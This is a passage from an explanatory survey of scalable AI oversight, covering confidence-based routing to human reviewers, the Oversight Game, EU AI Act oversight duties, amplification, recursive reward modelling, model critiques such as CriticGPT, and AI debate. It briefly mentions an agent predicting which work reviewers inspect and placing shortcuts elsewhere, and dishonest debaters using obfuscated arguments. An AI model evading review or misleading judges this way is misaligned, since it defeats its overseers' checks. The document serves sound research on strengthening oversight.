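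Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this danger as raters being "spoon-fed" an answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports, however, that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A quotation from a web page is quick to check, but checking a chain of reasoning about it may take as much work as doing the task from scratch.

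The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, the accuracy of unassisted individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence alone no longer helped them, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The raters' improvement is weak evidence about whether AI help erodes skill, because they had practised both with and without it.

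### Sending each case to the better judge

Hybridisation instead sends each case to whichever rater, human or AI, is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
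| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the result, because they were more accurate than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. The last step in the table may reflect practice as well as the evidence, since the assisted ratings came later and from the same pool of raters. In the final round, routing with unassisted raters reached 90.3%.

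The method depends on the AI's confidence being informative. For example, if an AI reports 95% confidence on 800 cases and 60% on another 200, and is right at exactly those rates, it gets $760 + 120 = 880$ of the 1,000 cases right. If people are right 75% of the time on any case and take the 200 uncertain ones, the total rises to $760 + 150 = 910$.

Now suppose the AI still gets 880 right, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. It is then right on 88% of both groups, and routing gets $704 + 150 = 854$ right. This is worse than using the AI alone, because people replaced it on cases where it was more accurate than they were.

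The damage is harder to see when the AI is overconfident on only one kind of case. Suppose that 100 of the 800 confident cases involve a new payment system, and the AI is right on only 30 of them while still reporting 95% confidence. Routing now gets $665 + 30 + 150 = 845$ cases right. People would have got 75 of the 100 payment cases right, but the rule never sends them any. The developer could discover this by having experts check a random sample of confident cases. In a sample of 40, the experts would find about five errors, instead of the two expected if the AI's confidence were accurate.

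An AI that exaggerates its confidence is much easier to handle if it still reports higher confidence on the cases it is more likely to get right. If it reports 99% where it should report 95%, and 90% where it should report 60%, the developer only has to raise the threshold to send the same 200 cases to people.

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Accuracy figures also don't capture the risk that an agent could predict which work people will inspect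 under a fixed routing rule and put its shortcuts elsewhere.

### The Oversight Game

An agent could also decide when to involve a person. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game with repeated moves. At each step, the agent has a planned action and chooses whether to carry it out alone or ask the person. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or check. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person checks; otherwise the action goes ahead.

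Overman and Bayati want to know when an agent that gains from acting alone can be relied on not to harm the person by doing so. They assume a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives. If either player changes only their own policy, their own value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The values of the agent and the person are then

$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U_{\text{agent}}(\pi_{\text{person}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{person}} = \Phi + U_{\text{person}}(\pi_{\text{agent}})$$

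where each private term $U$ depends only on the other player's policy. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that $U_{\text{person}}$ does not fall when the agent stops asking at some step. In other words, the person gets no separate benefit from being asked.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose acting alone raises the agent's value by 1. The agent's private term depends only on the person, so $\Phi$ must also have risen by 1. Under the second condition, the person's private term has not fallen, so their value rises by at least 1. But if being asked keeps up the person's skills, and this is worth 3 to them, the second condition fails and they lose 2 overall when the agent stops asking. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill, real overseers may often be in this position.

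A developer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small cost for each time the agent asks or the person checks. In one of their experiments the penalty is 50 and each cost is 0.1. If the agent's intended action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a check always prevents the harm, the average rewards for a single step are:

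| | Person trusts | Person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and checking together gives by far the best outcome. It is better than acting alone with no check whenever the chance of harm is above $0.2/50$, or 0.4%. If the person caught only 39% of faults, as the programmers did with silent defects, that threshold would rise to about 1%.

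Overman and Bayati prove that, if any fully safe pair of policies exists, one such pair uses the least oversight and neither player can improve on it alone while staying safe. However, the top left corner of the table is also a stable outcome. There, the agent never asks and the person never checks, and either one would only lose by changing alone. A larger penalty does not change this. The proof that learning settles on a stable outcome therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be the safe one.

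In their experiments it did. In a small grid world with lava that the agent had never been trained to avoid, the players learned to intervene at 28% of steps and the agent stopped entering the lava. The researchers then trained two language models on 114 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and tested them on 30 others. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe steps. But a language model also played the person, and the simulation defined which steps were risky and made every joint check succeed. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it did not test a reviewer who was tired, overconfident or inclined to believe the agent.

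The guarantee also covers only the actions that the developer has listed as unsafe. If the players' rewards differ at each step by private amounts of up to $\kappa$, the person can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the grid world, that limit is $400\kappa$.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse a decision, and intervene. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes this clause and turns the article into practical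 questions, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and whether the interface helps to reduce automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. When the duties do apply, awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues told theirs that the checks were incomplete. Overseers also need the time and authority to act on their doubts. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that without the right conditions, they may rubber-stamp the system's decisions and be blamed for outcomes they could not influence.

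## Can hard judgements be divided into ones that people can make?

An engineer who cannot judge forty changed files together may still be able to judge one of them. Several methods of scalable oversight therefore break a hard evaluation into smaller questions, have people or AI models answer them, and combine the answers into a verdict. This works only if the smaller answers are reliable and together settle the original question.

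### Building up from small questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person produces with the model's help. To answer a hard question, the person breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model, and works out an overall answer from the replies. The developers then train the model to give that answer without splitting the question. As the model improves, the person can use it to answer harder questions, so the developers repeat the cycle.

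At first $X$ answers at random, and the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, the person can split slightly harder questions into ones that $X$ can handle. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. Copies of $X$ could estimate costs, look for risks and assess how well each design serves different groups. The person decides how to weigh these, so $X$ learns the person's values along with the facts.

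The method was tested on five algorithmic puzzles, with a fixed program splitting the questions instead of a person. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the model must work out where a number ends up after many steps. The program splits a 32-step question into two 16-step questions, with the second starting from the answer to the first. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training used the splitting program 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Showing a model how to split questions may therefore take much less human work than answering them. But there were already known ways to split these puzzles, and the experiment does not show whether people can split realistic questions.

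A person could also examine the model itself with the model's help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification that repeats this inspection whenever training changes the model.

### Reviewing a long technical report

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to RLHF. A person trains simple agents first, then uses them to help judge the outputs of a more capable agent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), assuming that judging a result is often easier than producing it. In one of their examples, one agent writes research papers and a second agent helps people review them.

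Suppose engineers want to train an agent to write 200-page reports on whether old bridges can carry heavier lorries. Nobody has time to check every page, so the engineers first train helper models on smaller jobs. One helper redoes a calculation, one compares a figure with the original inspection record, and one summarises a chapter's argument. Engineers can judge each output in a few minutes, so they can train the helpers with ordinary RLHF.

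The writing agent then produces two reports on the same bridge. The helpers check both and find that a table in the first uses the steel strength of a different bridge. The engineer opens that page, confirms the error and prefers the second report. The engineers use many such comparisons to train a reward model for whole reports, and can then train the writing agent against it. The trained agent can later act as a helper, for instance by reporting on single bridges while people judge a plan for an entire road network.

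With each level, the person does a smaller share of the checking, and the helpers' mistakes affect the next agent's training. Leike and colleagues leave open whether these mistakes grow or shrink as levels are added.

They also require the list of checks to be complete. Suppose no helper checks whether the river has washed soil away from the bridge's foundations. A report that leaves this out loses no reward, as with an item missing from a rubric, and it may even gain some because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of checks and another point out what is missing. The engineers might not think to check the foundations themselves, but they would probably see why the check matters once an agent mentioned it.

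### Do the parts add up?

Suppose the verdict on the bridge depends on ten sub-judgements. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Some errors would not change the verdict, but missing a single weakness could lead to an unsafe bridge being judged safe.

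Errors also build up when questions are split repeatedly. In the puzzle with 64 numbers, doubling the number of steps requires two correct answers from the level below. If the model were right 99% of the time for two steps, the team would be right only 85% of the time for 32. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly from one level to the next for this reason, but the model still learned the puzzles.

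Repeating the sub-judgements can correct many errors. If three independent reviewers make each sub-judgement and the majority decides, the reliability of each rises from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance that all ten are right rises to 93%. But reviewers often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model. If two of the five percentage points of error come from mistakes that all three reviewers share, the chance that all ten are right is only 79%.

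A check against separate information works better. In one of the other puzzles, the model has to find the length of the shortest route between two points on a network. The program prompts the model for the first stop on the route and rejects the answer if the network has no direct link from the starting point to that stop. Comparing a measurement in the bridge report with the inspection record is a similar check, but there is no such record for whether a risk is acceptable.

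Some faults can be found only by comparing parts. Chapter 3 of the report might assume that one lorry crosses at a time, while chapter 8 uses a traffic forecast in which lorries cross in both directions. Each chapter is sound on its own, so a reviewer who sees only one will approve it. Ten chapters make 45 pairs, which helpers could compare, but 200 pages make 19,900, and some conflicts involve three or more pages. A helper could list every assumption about load for the engineer to compare, but someone would first have to think of asking about load.

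Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem. They point out that the trained model need not split the problem as the person does, and may learn to treat it as a whole. However, the model still learns from answers produced by splitting the problem. If the team always overlooks conflicts between chapters, the training answers won't reflect those conflicts.

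### Supervising single steps

Step-level supervision, or process supervision, divides a model's work into its successive steps, and a person or another model marks each step as good or bad. In mathematics, a solution can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out. Rewarding only the answer would reinforce both errors, while scoring each step would penalise them.

Outside mathematics, steps that each look sound can still produce a bad result. The refund agent might measure the software's speed, find the slowest step, remove it and run the tests. Each step looks sensible to someone who doesn't know what the removed code did. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to make agents safer, including process-based supervision, and notes that an agent's errors can compound before anyone notices. That is a good reason to check steps early, but it doesn't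 show that people can judge them correctly.

Experiments with subtasks provide some indirect evidence from outside mathematics. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model splits each question into subtasks, answers them, and reports its confidence in each answer. People answer the subtasks where its confidence is below 0.8, and the model combines all the answers into a final one.

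*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method and tested it on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible deception by AI models and unsafe plans by agents. Google's Gemini split each item into subtasks and answered those it was confident about. People could edit these answers, and they answered the remaining subtasks and reviewed the final response. The researchers took the most common verdict of three people on each item.

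The subtasks raised people's overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, because people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed unsafe plans, where missing a danger matters most, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

As with routing by confidence, people have little reason to examine the model's confident mistakes. On one set of questions about culture, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and people mostly reviewed its answers. In the bridge example, an engineer might see "no concern" already filled in beside the foundations. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of the conditions was observational, so they can't be sure the subtasks caused the differences. On two of the eight datasets, Gemini also had web search when it worked alone but not when it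 assisted people. The researchers didn't train a model on people's judgements of its steps, so the experiment tests only whether dividing the work helps people judge it.

### Critiques that point to possible faults

Developers can also leave the work undivided and have a model write a critique of it. The rater then decides whether each suspected fault is real, which is usually easier than finding it.

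In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Those who saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more faults, in roughly the same time per fault. The researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the faults reported with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% without, so the gain did not come from people accepting bad criticisms.

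The models sometimes detected that a summary was flawed but could not describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and describing flaws closed in larger models. A rater who sees only the written critique may therefore miss a problem that the model could have flagged.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. Other models often missed these bugs, because the contractors were asked to choose ones that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it easier for them to tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded good.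 OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they found more problems than they did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones than CriticGPT did.

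A critic's false alarms matter more when most of the work is sound. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of 100 programs are faulty, it flags 40 faulty programs and 10 sound ones. If only five are faulty, it flags four faulty programs and 19 sound ones. A reviewer who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next real fault too. Tests on code with planted bugs can therefore make a critic look more useful than it would be in ordinary review.

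A critic that makes more claims tends to find more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that lets developers choose how long the critiques should be, but they did not know which balance between real and false bugs would produce the best training data.

Researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who rechecked the example with its critique gave a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. People who rechecked flawless-rated examples without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic probably found real problems, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its selecting suspicious examples from any influence its critiques had on the people who read them.

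McAleese and colleagues did not train a new coding model on judgements made with CriticGPT's help, so they don't know whether the critiques would improve one. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones. The programs were also short, and the tests did not cover faults spread across many files, like those in the refund software.

Sharing one critique among several reviewers may make their judgements less independent. In a test from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original conference reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the closer agreement could be chance. But if a shared critique pulls ratings together, a majority vote will correct fewer of the critique's errors. Developers could also train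 critics to oppose the model, or give raters evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did.

### Letting experts rule answers out

All these methods need someone who can judge each part or each criticism. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer, but where each expert can say whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

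Suppose a question has four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. The evaluator picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the diagnosis in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has the right answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator can rule out one wrong answer. Across such questions, the evaluator then checks how often the ruled-out answer is the one the AI model gave.

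If the experts are reliable, they never rule out a correct answer. When the model is wrong, its answer is one of three wrong options, and a specialist who says "no" is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The specialist therefore catches a third of the model's errors. If specialists rule out the model's answer in 10% of cases, the model must be wrong in about 30% and right in about 70%. Yin and colleagues write this for $K$ options as

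$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated accuracy and $\hat{q}$ is the share of cases in which the model's answer was not ruled out. With $K = 4$ and $\hat{q} = 0.9$, this gives $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$, which matches.

The 10% must be a share of only the cases where the specialist said "no". In 1,000 cases, specialists will say "yes" in about 250 and "no" in about 750. If a model is 70% accurate, specialists will rule out its answer 75 times, which is 10% of 750. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 7.5%, which would wrongly put the model's accuracy at 77.5%.

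The estimate also assumes that every question has exactly one correct option, that each option belongs to one expert's field, and that the evaluator chooses experts at random. Experts' mistakes can distort the estimate considerably. If experts failed to recognise 20% of the cases in their own field, they would rule out some of the model's correct answers, and the estimate in this example would fall from 70% to about 59%.

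A rejection carries less information than a correct answer. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the evaluator needs

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

rejections for each correct answer they would otherwise have used. For four options and 70% accuracy, that is 3.9. For 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71. One of the paper's tests is close to the second case, since it asks a model to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and estimates from rejections alone varied widely there.

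On standard benchmarks, Yin and colleagues combined a few hundred correct answers with a larger number of rejections. In four of five tests, the combined estimate came within one percentage point of the model's accuracy on the full set of correct answers. In the fifth, which used a small set of difficult science questions, it was almost six points too high. They also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but the researchers reported the better result from two scoring methods, which may overstate the improvement.

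The researchers generated the rejections in these tests from the benchmarks' answer keys, without involving experts. The results therefore confirm the mathematics but do not show how reliably experts can rule out answers to questions that nobody can solve.

The method is also better at measuring a model than at judging one answer. In the example with four diagnoses, an answer that one specialist's "no" does not rule out is right 78% of the time, only slightly more than the 70% for all answers. Asking the other specialists would settle the case if the assumptions hold. Yin and colleagues suggest a similar approach to software faults, with engineers ruling out the components they know. But if the fault comes from how two components interact, each engineer could correctly say that their own component works, and every option would be ruled out.

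## Does debate between AI models help a less capable judge?

A second AI model could look for faults that nobody else has a reason to look for, such as a fault between components when each engineer checks only their own. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, and each wins only if the judge sides with it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 for questions too hard for people to settle alone. In theory, debate can settle extremely hard questions if the judge and debaters are ideal. Experiments with real judges have had mixed results, which depend heavily on what the judge doesn't know at the start.

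### Why an honest debater might win

Two models could debate the 200-page report on whether a bridge can carry heavier lorries, one arguing that it can and the other that it can't. The second model points out that a table on page 61 uses the steel strength of a different bridge. The first might reply that this bridge was rebuilt with the same steel, and the second might then produce an inspection record that mentions no rebuilding. Without reading the whole report, the judge has to decide only whether the record supports the claim that the bridge wasn't rebuilt.

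Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend every part of its case, and each defence may require another false claim, while its opponent needs to find only one weak point. If this holds, a model's best strategy for winning is to argue for the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model tries to convince the judge of one answer. The consultant has the same knowledge as a debater, but no opponent challenges its claims.

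### What the complexity result guarantees

The theory treats the judge as a fast and reliable checking procedure $v$. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, describe the game this way. A Proposer gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and makes an argument $a_1$. A Responder replies with $b_1$, and they continue in turn. If each of them speaks twice, the answer $y$ is correct exactly when

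$$\exists a_1\, \forall b_1\, \exists a_2\, \forall b_2 :\; v \text{ accepts } y \text{ for } x \text{ after hearing } a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$$

In words, the Proposer has an opening argument that lets it counter any reply from the Responder with a second argument. That second argument makes the judge accept the answer, whatever the Responder says next. Longer debates follow the same pattern. A Proposer can therefore always win if its answer is correct, and always loses to a perfect Responder if its answer is wrong.

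In chess, for example, debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win within 20 moves. With about 30 legal moves in each position, checking every possible line of play would mean examining about $10^{59}$ games. Instead, the debaters play one game, and the one who made the claim plays White. If the claim is true and both play perfectly, White wins. The judge only has to know the rules and follow at most 40 moves, 20 by each side.

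In the theory, the judge alone can settle only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the problem. If the number of rounds can also grow moderately, debate lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is far larger than P.

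The result shows that a winning strategy exists, but the debaters still have to find it. In the chess example, a model that plays imperfectly could lose from a winning position, and the judge would then reject a true claim. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI models will ever solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. They expect a model's advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned about the world, which the theory leaves out.

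The result also requires a judge who never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. They constructed problems in which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if $k$ of the verdicts can be wrong. If $d$ is 5 and the judge errs 20 times, the learner makes on the order of 100 mistakes. A learner shown the answers directly, with 20 of them wrong, makes roughly 20 mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. In the worst case, then, a judge's occasional errors can do more damage in debate than in ordinary labelling. In other constructed problems, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would learn them quickly.

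### Arguments that nobody can refute

In the original theory, an honest debater might have to explore an enormous number of possibilities to find its winning argument. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with far more.

Suppose a question can be settled by a calculation of a million steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, the other names the first step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. This assumes that the calculation is short enough for the honest model to carry out and that a person can judge its steps. If some steps depend on uncertain human judgements, small changes in those judgements must also have only a limited effect on the result.

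Often a model has no such procedure. It may have learned from thousands of bridges that a certain design tends to fail, without being able to derive this step by step. A dishonest opponent can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains an error neither debater can locate. The idea came from debate research with human participants at OpenAI. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the team spent late 2019 looking for ways to help evaluators get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators didn't know.

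For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because no factor lies in the lower half of the possible range and none lies in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which, so it has to guess which half to dispute. The dishonest debater then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the opponent has about a one in a thousand chance of having picked the half that contains a factor every time.

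The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test, but many questions may have no such short proof. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because sound arguments can be long too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

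Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, one of which is false. The estimator gives every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them hold is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, so the judge doesn't accept the conclusion. The prover doesn't know where the error is, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

However, the estimator can also assign 99.9% to each step of an honest prover's sound argument of the same length. Each estimate is then wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for the prover to prove. If the estimator assigned 99.99% to each step instead, the conclusion would have a probability of 90%. The protocol therefore works only if the honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the estimates for its parts change slightly. An argument with nine separate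 lines of evidence, any five of which would be enough, is stable, while a long chain in which every step matters is not. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for oversight have stable arguments.

### People judging debates

Early experiments tested whether debates help people answer questions about stories from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't read the story were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same arrangement and also found that debate helped weaker judges. People judged better than AI models under every protocol in that study.

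A judge who can't see the story learns a lot from any relevant quotation, so these gains may come more from access to evidence than from better reasoning about it. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

Two later experiments tested people who already held beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim true or false, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, asking questions during the rounds, and judged the claim again. The models could cite reference sources. The experiment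 covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower point, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged one case, and the study collected 507 human judgements under five conditions.

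| Study and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, consultancy didn't help because the consultants talked many people out of right answers as well as wrong ones. They argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Consultants arguing for the right answer changed the minds of 75% of the people who had started out wrong, but those arguing for the wrong answer also changed the minds of 51% of the people who had started out right. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

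Debate also gave people a better sense of how sure they should be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying they were 50% sure.

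Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. The paper calls the smaller gap non-significant in the text (p = 0.2) but significant in a chart caption. With about 220 sessions in each condition, chance could easily produce a 4.7-point gap. The experiment had no group that only read the sources for the same 11 minutes, so some of the improvement after debate may come from extra time and evidence.

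The gain that Carro and colleagues found is larger but comes from fewer people. Of the 92 participants, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final score is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people that difference could still be due to chance. The initial score was low because the study deliberately included people with false beliefs, which left more room to improve.

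The last row of the table comes from a test of whether people learn something general. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate transfers to these questions. Their data don't establish this, because the result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the uncertainty interval ran from 49% to 67%. The similarity between 57.6% and 58.4% also doesn't show that the two effects are equal, since the difference could be as large as 13 or 15 points in either direction.

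People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Of all the participants who read a debate on their question, 61% answered correctly, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and have the other questions judged another way, though a cutoff of 85% confidence kept only 28% of the verdicts.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

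If debate helps AI judges as it seems to help people, developers could use cheap, weak models to supervise strong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether it does on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule. The judge could see the whole task and the proposed answer.

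This version of debate differs from Irving's. A proposer writes an answer and argues for it, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a position it considers false. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. In both conditions, the judge then decides whether the answer is correct.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 43%, because it never catches an error.

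| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

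The last column covers a reviewed sample of correct verdicts. Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters most if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because approving an incorrect answer would then reinforce it.

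According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less themselves once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion instead.

A stronger judge needs the critic less. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the debaters, the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69% to 81%, while its score after debate stayed at about 84%, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3. Simplifying the judge's instructions also improved its score without a critic, which cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points.

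The full debate did not measurably improve judges' scores over the critic's opening statement alone, so the useful part may be a single independent critique, much like those that helped people find bugs in code. By contrast, a second consultant, which writes and defends its own answer, made no clear difference in the first pairing and lowered the weaker judge's score in the last.

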